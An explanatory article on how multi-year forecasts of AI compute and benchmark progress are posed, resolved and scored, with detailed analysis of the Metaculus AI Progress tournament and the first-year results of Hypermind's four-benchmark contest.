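# Long-horizon forecasting of AI compute and benchmark progress, and how forecasts are scored years later

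## How a multi-year question on AI progress is posed and scored

Long-horizon forecasts of AI progress are numerical predictions, made one to ten or more years ahead, of how well artificial intelligence systems will do on standard tests and how much computing power developers will use to build them. Since about 2019, forecasting contests, expert panels and prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) have collected such forecasts from specialists and the public. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. A fair comparison requires special methods, many of them from meteorology and statistics.

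A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A system that solves 400 of a benchmark's 500 mathematics problems scores 80%. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

People forecast compute and benchmark scores for somewhat different reasons. Compute requires money and electricity, takes years to build up, and has tended to grow alongside model capability, so a forecast of compute is partly a forecast of investment and partly one of capability. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, although a high score on 500 math problems is stronger evidence of performance on those problems than of general mathematical skill. Both are practical to forecast because someone usually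 publishes a figure, or at least an estimate.

### Three ways of asking

Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts and keeps score, gives three general forms for a question: whether an event will happen by a date, when it will happen, and what value a quantity will have on a date. For a benchmark they become:

- Will the best score pass 80% by the end of 2029?
- When will the best score first pass 80%?
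- What will the best score be at the end of 2029?

These are closely related. Write $M(t)$ for the highest score that any system has reached by date $t$, and $T_m$ for the first date on which the record reaches $m$. Records never fall, so the record at date $t$ is at least $m$ exactly when $T_m$ is no later than $t$:

$$P(M(t) \ge m) = P(T_m \le t)$$

All three questions can be shown on one grid, with dates along one side and scores along the other. Each cell holds the probability that the record has reached that score by that date. The yes/no question covers a single cell, the question about the value covers every score at one date, and the question about timing covers every date at one score. A forecaster whose three answers are inconsistent has made a mistake.

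Each question format also loses some information. If a yes/no question asks whether the best benchmark score will reach 80%, scores of 79% and 35% both count as No, and reaching 80% in the first month counts the same as reaching it in the last. Choosing the threshold itself requires a forecast. If it is chosen poorly, everyone gives a probability of 98% and people learn little from the question.

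A question that asks for the value on a fixed date records how far progress has gone, but not when it got there. A record of 97% at the end of 2029 may have been set in 2026. In that case the benchmark has reached saturation, meaning the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and forecasters who disagreed sharply about the speed of progress all look right. The question's range also matters. Metaculus lets a question have open or closed bounds, and if the upper bound is closed, a forecaster who expects compute to exceed the bound the question's author chose cannot record that belief.

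Timing questions, in which forecasters predict when a milestone will be reached, measure the speed of progress but not the level on any other date. They resolve only when the milestone is reached, so five years into a set of such questions, the resolved ones are those where progress was fast. Organisers reduce this bias by setting a final date and offering "later than this" as an answer, so that questions where progress was slow can also be scored.

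### What a usable question contains

A usable question names a quantity, a date and a resolution source, which is the page, dataset or organization whose figure decides the answer. The official decision on the answer is called the resolution. The question also needs rules for edge cases. "AI will be superhuman at mathematics by 2030" can't be checked because it has a date but no measurable quantity or resolution source. Metaculus compares a question's text to a legal contract because forecasters agree to let it determine their scores.

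A question about a benchmark score has to specify the version of the test, the number of attempts per problem, and the harness, meaning the software and rules around the model during the test. It also has to specify which date counts, since a developer may train a model in October, test it in December and publish the score in February. GJ Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme. Its rulebook, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, distinguishes "as of" a date from "before" a date. An "as of" question generally stays open to the end, while a "before" question closes as soon as the event occurs. The site uses the day the event occurs, not the day the press reports it.

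A question that asks whether a score will "pass 80%" leaves unclear how a score of exactly 80% should resolve. Rounding can also change the outcome. If a leaderboard rounds 79.96% to 80.0%, the question can resolve Yes instead of No. GJ Open does not round by default.

Missing and revised data cause more trouble, and the platforms treat them differently. By default, GJ Open resolves a question on the first release of the data and ignores later revisions. If a source has not been updated, GJ Open uses the latest available data for questions about a maximum, minimum or total over a period, but it keeps a question about a particular report open until that report appears. Metaculus' administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent, and they sometimes reverse a resolution that proves mistaken. Compilers of training compute estimates may revise them a year later, so these rules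 can determine which forecasts are scored as correct.

When a question cannot be resolved, the organisers annul it, which means they close it without an answer and score no forecast on it. Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for this: "Ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened in the world, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't specify how to resolve given those facts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical rate of annulment on Metaculus at roughly 8%. For the same paper, an expert checked 100 questions written by the team's software and found three that needed annulment because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data collection, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the figure. Those questions ran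 for about three months. Over five years a source has far more time to disappear, and Metaculus warns that questions are harder to write the farther ahead they look. Annulment can also disadvantage forecasters who expected fast progress, because they lose their score if a question is annulled after maintainers retire a benchmark that models have outgrown.

### Scoring one forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes with probability 0.7 that the record will pass 80% in time. Let $p$ be the probability she reports, and let $y$ be 1 if the record passes and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error:

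$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

Lower is better. (GJ Open adds the squared errors for both answers, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and a 70% forecast of something that happens gets 0.18 there instead of 0.09. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check for this factor of two.)

What should she report? If her real belief is $q$, the score she expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

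The first term on the right does not depend on what she reports, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. With $q = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, which is worse.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a formula with this property as a proper scoring rule, or a strictly proper one if honesty is the only best policy. Some sensible-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose the organisers simply award the probability she gave to the correct answer. She then expects 0.58 for reporting her honest 0.7, 0.66 for reporting 0.9, and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar example with a die, where under that formula giving a six a 5% chance scores higher on average than giving it the true 17%. A proper rule guarantees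 only that honesty gives the best average score, so prizes that go only to the top few can still give forecasters a reason to misreport.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is $\ln p$ after a Yes and $\ln(1-p)$ after a No. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. (Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent statistical writing, reverse the sign so that lower is better.) Like the Brier score, the log score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a better score from reporting 0.7 (−0.61) than from reporting 0.9 (−0.76). The two rules treat extreme probabilities differently. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains her 0.009 in log score if she is right and loses her a further 2.3 if she is wrong, whereas the Brier score of the wrong forecast barely changes, from 0.98 to just under 1. Metaculus prefers log scores because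 it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so a contest's choice of rule can affect who wins.

For a question about a value or a date the forecaster gives a whole distribution. The log score then uses the height of her probability density at the true value. The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

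$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the probability she gives to a result of $x$ or less, $y$ is the actual result, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise. At any single $x$, the squared difference between $F(x)$ and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is the Brier score of a yes/no question with its threshold at $x$. The CRPS adds up these scores over every threshold, so it doesn't depend on someone's choice of 80%. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast.

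Suppose one forecaster of a benchmark score spreads her probability evenly from 60 to 100, and another spreads hers evenly from 75 to 85. If the result is 80, the wide forecast has a CRPS of 3.3 points and the narrow one 0.8. If the result is 95, the wide forecast scores 9.0 and the narrow one 13.3. Under the log score, the narrow forecast would get minus infinity in the second case, because it gave 95 no probability. Metaculus avoids this by adding a thin uniform layer to every forecaster's density. The CRPS gives credit for a near miss, while the log score depends only on the density at the actual result. With compute, forecasters and scorers do better to work in logarithms throughout, because otherwise the questions with the largest numbers dominate the overall score.

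### Calibration

Calibration is one of two qualities that scores combine. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, a quarter of the events they give a 25% chance occur. One question cannot show calibration, because a 70% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not.

Numeric forecasts need a slightly different test. For each question, the scorer computes $F(y)$, the position of the true value $y$ in the forecast distribution. A result at the forecaster's median gives 0.5, and a result that she thought only 5% likely to be exceeded gives 0.95. If her distributions are right, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1, because she gives each result a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile, another 10% chance of falling between her 10th and 20th percentiles, and so on.

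Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe what an uneven histogram of the positions indicates. A U shape, with too many results in both tails, often means the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. Forecasters who consistently underestimate AI progress would produce a slope, with too many results in the top tenths of their distributions.

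An even histogram is necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which a quantity depended on a visible current state plus noise. One forecaster used the current state perfectly, while another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution each time. Both had even histograms, but the second forecaster's 90% intervals were wider on average (4.65 units against 3.29) and her CRPS was worse (0.78 against 0.56). Her forecasts were less sharp, meaning less concentrated, and Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as calibration allows. A panel that gives every benchmark a range from 20% to 100% may be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are too wide to be useful.

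### Better than what?

A CRPS of 9 points is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a uniform guess, which means 50% on a yes/no question (always a Brier score of 0.25) or a flat distribution over the allowed range. In an analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus reported an average CRPS, on a rescaled range, of 0.172 for the flat distribution and 0.096 for its community's aggregate forecast, which is 44% lower. The aggregate was a median of individual forecasts that gave recent ones more weight.

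Metaculus builds the same comparison into its Baseline score. On a yes/no question the score is $100(1 + \log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer, so 50% scores 0 and certainty scores 100. A forecaster at 80% gets +68 if right and −132 if wrong. Metaculus says the uniform guess is "pretty easy to beat", but even a perfect forecast doesn't always beat it. Peter Muehlbacher, in a comment on an analysis of Metaculus' AI forecasts, pointed out that a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a uniform guess only two times in three, because one throw in three lands on a total that is less likely than the uniform guess assumes. How often someone beats the uniform guess is therefore a poor measure, even if the average margin is a fair one.

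A tougher test is to score forecasters against each other. Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100, so the Peer scores on any question sum to zero. GJ Open instead subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's own. These relative scores correct for difficulty, since a hard question is hard for everybody, but they don't show whether everybody was wrong. Someone still ranks first even if the whole field expects a benchmark to end at 50% and it ends at 90%.

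It is also worth comparing forecasts with a mechanical baseline. The standard one in weather forecasting is persistence, or "no change". Gneiting and colleagues tested it on 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a site in the north-western United States. They took the latest reading as the central guess and used the method's 19 most recent errors to set the spread around it. Persistence scored a CRPS of 1.20 metres per second, surprisingly close to the 1.12 of a conventional statistical model and the 0.97 of the best model, which also used data from nearby weather stations.

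Unlike wind speeds, AI benchmark records only go up, so "no change" is a weak baseline and trend extrapolation is a fairer one. The result depends on which trend is extrapolated. Suppose the record was 50% last year and is 60% now. A straight line gives 70% next year and 110% in five years, which is impossible. A straight line in the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) gives 69% next year and 92% in five years. The two forecasts differ by only 1 percentage point after one year but by 18 after five, so anyone who claims that a panel beat "the trend" over several years should specify the curve. For compute, the natural choice is a constant growth factor, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

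### Forecasts that change while the question is open

Most platforms let people update their forecasts until a question closes. This hardly matters when a question is open for a month, but when it is open for four years, a single forecaster may make a four-year forecast, a two-year forecast and a forecast in the final week, and the organisers must decide which to score.

Scoring the last forecast rewards keeping up with the news but barely measures foresight at a long horizon (the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome). Scoring the first forecast, or the one standing on a fixed early date (which Metaculus calls a spot score), isolates long-range judgement but gives forecasters no reason to update. Averaging scores over time rewards both foresight and updating to some extent. Muehlbacher favoured averages for AI questions partly because many had closed more than a year before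 they resolved, which made the last forecast much harder to get right than usual.

Methods for averaging a forecaster's daily scores differ in how they treat days without a forecast. GJ Open gives no Brier score for the days before a person's first forecast, then scores every day after that, carrying the forecast forward until the person changes it. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, object that this ignores timing, so a forecaster can get an excellent average by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. They discuss two fixes that still weight all days equally. One gives the days without a forecast the group's average score, and the other gives them the score of a uniform guess. Their own proposal also scores those days as a uniform guess, but it gives later days more weight. In the simplest version, a day's weight is proportional to its number.

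Four imaginary forecasters estimate the probability that a benchmark record will be above 80% at the end of the fourth year. The record does end above 80%. Ana gives 0.8 throughout. Ben gives no forecast for three years, then gives 0.95. Clara gives 0.9 for two years and 0.3 for the next two, while David gives 0.3 for two years and then 0.9. The table shows their Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, and the last column uses weights that rise each year.

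| | Year-one forecast | Last forecast | Average, silence ignored | Average, silence as 50% | Later years weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ben | none | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Clara | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| David | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Ben has the best score in the third column because he abstained. Clara and David tie under both equal-weight averages, although she was right early and he was right late. Schuler and colleagues would break the tie in David's favour. They argue that forecasting gets easier as information arrives, so late errors are less excusable, and that someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at the start. This is a reasonable view of skill, but an odd one for long-range AI forecasts, whose users want to know what to believe in year one. Clara is the best of the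 four on that measure.

The evidence supports the objection to the plain average more strongly than it supports late weighting as the remedy. In simulations with 200 artificial forecasters, every alternative tracked true skill more closely than the plain average did, but the advantage of the late-weighted versions disappeared when skill was unrelated to delay. In real data from 9,694 people and 498 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015, the late-weighted score agreed almost perfectly with an equal-weight score that treated days without a forecast as uniform guesses. Most of the correction seems to come from counting those days. The questions were open for 112 days on average, so it is unclear how the scores would compare over several years.

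*FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents on replayed world events, scores a forecast relative to a reference forecast on each day the agent holds it. Each day has equal weight, and days without a forecast score zero. A forecast made early therefore counts on more days, whether it is good or bad.

A different fault appears when a question can end early. A question on whether a benchmark score will pass 80% can resolve Yes at any time, but No only at the deadline. Suppose a four-year question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes at the end of year one and no chance after that, and its score is averaged only over the time it was open. The year-one forecast then makes up the whole average if the answer is Yes, but only a quarter of it if the answer is No. The forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by saying 31% in year one, about three times what she believes, and zero afterwards. *Alignment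 Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves a similar result for Brier scores multiplied by participation rate, the share of days on which a person had a forecast standing, and finds the incentive to misreport practically unbounded. GJ Open's 2023 rulebook still multiplies its relative score by that rate. Metaculus fixes the weights in advance by averaging over the question's whole scheduled life and entering zeros for the time after an early resolution. This can leave people who were right with small scores, which sometimes confuses them.

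Even fixed weights do not keep forecasts honest if the forecaster is impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that scoring after the event encourages dishonest forecasts of timing from anyone who prefers a reward now to the same reward later, because an early event also brings the reward early. They find strong evidence in forecasting tournament data that people respond to this incentive, and conclude that existing forecasts of this type probably overstate the chance of early occurrence. "When will a system first pass 80%?" is a question of this type, and its possible reward dates are years apart. Rewarding forecasters sooner would weaken the incentive, which is part of the appeal of reciprocal scoring, where organisers compare a forecast with another group's forecasts instead of the outcome.

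## The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasting questions on AI from Metaculus. Metaculus put them to the public in a tournament that opened in December 2020. Javier Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Hypermind, another forecasting company, ran the same questions in parallel.

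### Questions and prizes

The questions fell into four groups: benchmarks, compute, numbers of papers and economic indicators. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020), a typical benchmark question, forecasters estimated the highest share of photographs that any model would label correctly with its first guess, as of 14 June 2021. The questions on papers covered how many preprints researchers would post to arXiv in fields such as computer vision. The economic indicators included Alphabet's market value and the weight of technology companies in the S&P 500.

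Most of the compute questions concerned the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Metaculus question *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* covered the combined speed of all 500 machines (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). Others covered the speed of the fastest machine and the United States' share of the total.

Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* covered value for money in graphics chips (GPUs), on which developers train most AI models. Prieto's summary describes this as operations per dollar, but the question used G3D Mark, PassMark's score for how well a chip draws 3D graphics. PassMark's *Price Performance* chart divides that score by the lowest price among affiliated retailers. The answer could therefore fall because retailers raised their prices, even if chips kept getting faster.

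Metaculus offered $43,500 in prizes for forecasts and $6,500 for essays. It ran three rounds, with questions due about 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Each round was open to forecasts for roughly two months, so even the last forecasts were made at least four months before the answers were known. Points depended on accuracy and on beating the rest of the community, averaged over the time a question was open. The forecasting prizes went to the top five in each round and the top five overall.

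The longest questions could not fit this scheme because Metaculus wanted to pay the winners before those questions resolved. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), these questions did not affect anyone's score or rank, but contestants had to answer them to qualify for a prize. Contestants therefore lost nothing by entering a careless number. Metaculus set the cut-off at about mid-February 2022, which would have excluded the two-year questions as well, but its *Contests* page shows that it eventually scored people on up to 26 of the 30 questions in the two-year round. Of the 76 people ranked there, 25 have scores on all 26.

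### Bias by category

Prieto studied Metaculus' aggregate forecast, a proprietary combination of everyone's predictions, rather than individual contestants. For each question, he took the aggregate as it stood when the question closed and found the true answer's position in that distribution. Where a lower number meant faster progress, he reversed the scale, so a high position always meant AI had progressed faster than the crowd expected.

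He found no bias across all 69 questions together. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far results depart from an even spread by finding the largest gap, at any point on the scale, between the share of results at or below that point and the share an even spread would put there. The largest gap was about 13 percentage points. With 69 independent results, it would have to exceed about 16 points to reject an even spread at the usual 5% level.

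The categories looked very different from one another. In this table, an unbiased set of forecasts would have an average position near 50%.

| Category | Resolved questions | Average position of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63% |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% |
| Compute | 10 | 24% |
| Numbers of papers | 17 | 23% |
| All | 69 | 44% |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that. Pooling the questions hid these errors because they roughly balanced, making the histogram look even. Benchmark results filled the top of the scale, including the 17 highest positions, while the rest clustered towards the bottom.

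The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, although Prieto was less sure about the economic indicators, whose confidence interval overlapped the benchmark interval by two percentage points. These tests treat the questions as independent, but the 32 benchmark results come from only 13 benchmarks and composite indices, most of them with questions for two or three dates. One early breakthrough can push the results for all the later dates above the forecasts, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

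Splitting the benchmark questions by due date makes a bigger difference. The 21 that came due within about a year of closing have an average position of 71%, while the 11 that came due after about two years average 47%. The crowd underestimated benchmark progress over months, but there is no sign that it did over two years.

The short-range error seems to have come from giving too much weight to the current record. In February 2021 the crowd put half its probability for the June record on COCO, an object-detection benchmark, between 57.3 and 57.6, so it was forecasting almost no change. A paper published about a month later beat the current record, and the June record was 58.7. Records move in jumps, so a few weeks without a new one are weak evidence about what comes next, but the crowd narrowed its forecasts as if they were strong evidence.

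Scores on some benchmarks hardly changed over two years. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94 in both June 2021 and February 2023, while the median forecast was 91.85. Five of the 11 two-year questions also excluded models trained on extra data, which may have kept out some of the strongest systems. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the answers for two dates equalled the lowest value the question allowed, so their positions were automatically zero, which artificially lowers the averages of both groups. The contrast remains without those two questions, with averages of 75% and 52%.

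A few recorded answers are also uncertain. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) gives the June 2021 result as 118.29, but Prieto used 120.87. Both figures are above the crowd's upper quartile, so the crowd's forecast was too low in either case.

### What the compute questions measured

The overestimate of compute is weak evidence of how people forecast AI's use of computing power, because only two of the ten resolved questions were about training AI. Six concerned the TOP500, and Prieto doubted that the list has much to do with AI. As far as he could tell, its machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no GPUs. The crowd's median forecasts of the list's combined speed were 3.17 exaFLOPS for June 2021, 3.95 for November 2021 and 5.42 for November 2022, and the actual figures were 2.80, 3.04 and 4.86.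 All three medians were too high, but they were forecasts of supercomputer purchases by governments and laboratories. The two questions on the American share are even harder to interpret as forecasts of progress, since the share can rise when another country reports fewer machines.

The two GPU questions produced the worst scores in the tournament. For June 2021, the crowd expected about 63 points of G3D Mark per dollar, and the answer was 40.8. For January 2022, it expected about 69, and the answer was 23.2, far below the lowest value the question allowed. Prieto blamed a surge in GPU prices, which meant that even a perfect forecast of the speed of new chips would have scored badly. He attributed the surge to supply disruption after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

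On the two questions about the largest training run, the answers fell below the crowd's median but within its range. These answers are still unsettled. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days)* later showed 321,000 petaFLOPS-days for January 2022, where Prieto had 13,542, and 31,700 for February 2023. The maximum to date cannot decrease over time, so Metaculus' two figures cannot both be right.

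It is similarly unclear how relevant the paper counts are. The crowd apparently expected earlier exponential growth to continue, but growth slowed. Prieto noted that over six months, the number of preprints may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's underlying growth.

He was wary of concluding from the whole pattern that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, partly because of these weak proxies and partly because most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results by due date are another reason for caution. Much of the error on the economic questions came from the fall in technology shares in 2022, which left the crowd's median for Alphabet's market value 75% too high.

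### Accuracy against a uniform guess

The aggregate's average log score was 0.701, where a uniform guess over the question's range scores zero. Prieto does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, the crowd's probability density at the true answer was typically 2.0 times that of the uniform guess ($e^{0.701}$), and if the base is 2, the ratio is 1.6. A forecaster would get a ratio of 2.0 by correctly ruling out half of the range and guessing uniformly over the rest.

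About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform guess. Forecasts about benchmarks did worst, with 19 of 32 beating it, compared with 29 of 37 in the other categories. When forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be far off. The answer was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

The average score depends heavily on a few questions. Four benchmark questions on which the record apparently had not changed contributed half of all the points in the tournament, and without them the average drops to 0.37. Removing only the two GPU questions raises it to 0.93. The median score, 0.868, is less sensitive to a few questions. On three of the four benchmark questions, the crowd had put most of its probability on little or no change. On the fourth, Montezuma's Revenge for February 2023, its median forecast was more than 30 times the answer, but it had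 also put a narrow peak of probability at the bottom of the range, where the answer fell. Narrow forecasts of no change earned the crowd some of its best scores and some of its worst.

Metaculus' average for all resolved continuous questions on the site was 2.17, equivalent to a density ratio of 8.8 if the logarithm is natural or 4.5 if it is base 2. Prieto suggested that the AI questions were harder or attracted less careful forecasting, despite the prize money. Many of the AI questions also closed unusually early, as Muehlbacher pointed out, which could also explain the difference. The score also depends on how wide a range question writers set, since a uniform guess over a narrow range is already a fairly good forecast. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is too large to dismiss, but these factors make it an unreliable measure of how much worse people are at forecasting AI.

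Muehlbacher, who works for Metaculus, also disputed Prieto's conclusion that the crowd "narrowly beats chance". Metaculus's own CRPS comparison with a flat distribution supports him, though it covers a different set of questions. In his most useful challenge, a comment on the forum version of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, he asked Prieto how likely Metaculus was to underestimate benchmarks again on a comparable number of new questions. New questions are the right test of whether a difference found by dividing 69 results into categories reflects a lasting bias or chance.

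### Accuracy and horizon

Prieto found no evidence that forecasts were less accurate on questions with longer horizons. He fitted a straight line to the log scores against the number of days between a question's closing and its resolution. The slope was indistinguishable from zero, with or without adjusting for question category. Average scores grouped by horizon also showed no steady decline, at 0.82 for four to ten months, 0.51 for ten to twelve months and 0.73 for about two years.

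This does not show that horizon makes no difference. The 95% interval for the slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002 a day, and the resolved questions spanned about 600 days, so the data are compatible with the score rising or falling by as much as 1.2 over that range. For example, the crowd's score could have fallen from 1.3 on the shortest questions to 0.1 on the longest, which is barely better than a uniform guess.

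The scoring may also hide a decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Question writers tend to set a wider range for distant dates. The GPU question, for example, ran from 35 to 95 for June 2021 and from 40 to 120 for January 2022. A uniform guess over a wider range is easier to beat, so the log score can stay level while the errors grow. On the number of computer vision papers, the crowd's median was 6% too high for a six-month period, 14% for one year and 20% for two.

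The main limitation is that no question with a horizon much beyond two years had resolved by June 2023. The result therefore provides no evidence about the accuracy of five- or ten-year forecasts, which the longest questions were included to test.

Scores also had no correlation with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. Prieto thought a crowd of 25 might already have captured nearly all the benefit of averaging.

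### Other analyses of Metaculus' AI record

Metaculus had run an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, on a separate part of its site, for a mixture of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. By 2023, 34 of these had resolved, 23 yes/no and 11 numeric. The average log score on the numeric questions was 1.766, well above the tournament's 0.701. This is weak evidence that the more select group forecast better, because it rests on only 11 questions, which were different from the tournament's and had different ranges.

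Prieto found no bias in the earlier series either. The forecasts on yes/no questions showed a hint of underconfidence. They would have fitted the outcomes best with their log-odds roughly doubled, which turns a 70% forecast into about 85%. The confidence interval just included perfect calibration, so the apparent underconfidence may be noise.

Prieto also describes three analyses of Metaculus' wider record on AI questions. One, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Another, from March 2023, found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on a selection of AI questions than on its questions in general, and that accuracy was lower on questions where forecasters updated their predictions more often.

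Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved by then, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numeric. Its forecasts were significantly better than chance on both types and somewhat better than the critics' smaller sample had indicated, but still worse than the site's average. Both sides therefore agreed that the crowd's AI forecasts were better than chance but worse than its forecasts on other topics. They disagreed mainly about how much better than chance the AI forecasts were.

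The 2021 result and Prieto's are compatible because forecasters can overestimate some kinds of AI progress and underestimate others. Going by Prieto's categories, the crowd could look too optimistic on a set made up mostly of compute and paper questions, and too pessimistic on one made up mostly of short-range benchmark questions.

### Questions still open

At least one more result has come in since Prieto's analysis. The GPU question resolved at 80.1 for a third date, almost double the figure for June 2021, which fits his view that the earlier misses reflected a temporary rise in prices. In late 2024, Metaculus still had two later dates open on that question, with median forecasts of 213 and 236, and two on the combined speed of the TOP500, with medians of 20.8 and 78.4 exaFLOPS.

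Other questions have not yet resolved. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days)* (2021) closed to forecasts in March 2025 and is scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2030. Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) concerns the fastest machine on the June 2030 list. The crowd's median forecast is 49.9 exaFLOPS, with an interquartile range of 20 to 114. To reach the median, performance would have to grow about 65% a year from 1.10 exaFLOPS in November 2022.

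People could revise that forecast from January 2021 until March 2025, so the final median had a horizon of about five years. A scorer who wants to measure the crowd's accuracy over nine years will have to use the forecasts from early 2021, which contestants made knowing that the answer would not affect their prizes.

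## The Hypermind contest on four benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Hypermind opened another AI contest, with only six questions. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the questions and discussed the early forecasts in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021). Four questions each covered one benchmark, and forecasters predicted the best score on it as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The other two concerned compute use by countries and organisations. Forecasters could revise their answers for later dates after seeing the early results, so the contest tested whether they learned from their mistakes.

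### The benchmarks and the prizes

MATH consists of high-school competition problems with no answer choices. Steinhardt's group helped create it. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems, and Steinhardt thought most people would solve fewer than half. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The best score was about 50% when the contest opened.

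The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what people are doing with objects in short videos. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and robust accuracy is the share that a system still labels correctly after an adversary slightly alters the pixels to fool it.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, quotes the rules for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The answer was the highest score reported by the resolution date in a paper or an AI laboratory's official announcement, even if the model was unreleased. Models could not train on MATH's test problems or specifically on MMLU data. Steinhardt himself decided ambiguous cases on MATH, and he admitted that it was "a bit sketchy" for him to forecast the result as well.

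Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, for a total of $30,000. The prize money rose from $3,000 for the 2022 answers to $12,000 for the 2025 answers, so 40% of the total depended on the most distant date. Between 60 and 70 people took part, an average of about $80 per person per benchmark over four years. The fixed pool also gave contestants an incentive not to share their reasoning, because any money one person won left less for the others.

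### The first year

The table compares the crowd's central forecasts from 2021 with the records on 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four questions had been independent, a calibrated crowd would have seen two or more results outside its 90% intervals about one time in 20. The real chance was higher because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence of a mistake than the number of misses. The crowd had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the record was almost three years ahead of the forecast.

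The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. That delay would barely have changed the answer to a question about when the record would first pass 50%. The MMLU record, by contrast, passed the crowd's June 2022 forecast months before the deadline. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, which was already above the forecast, and its Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022.

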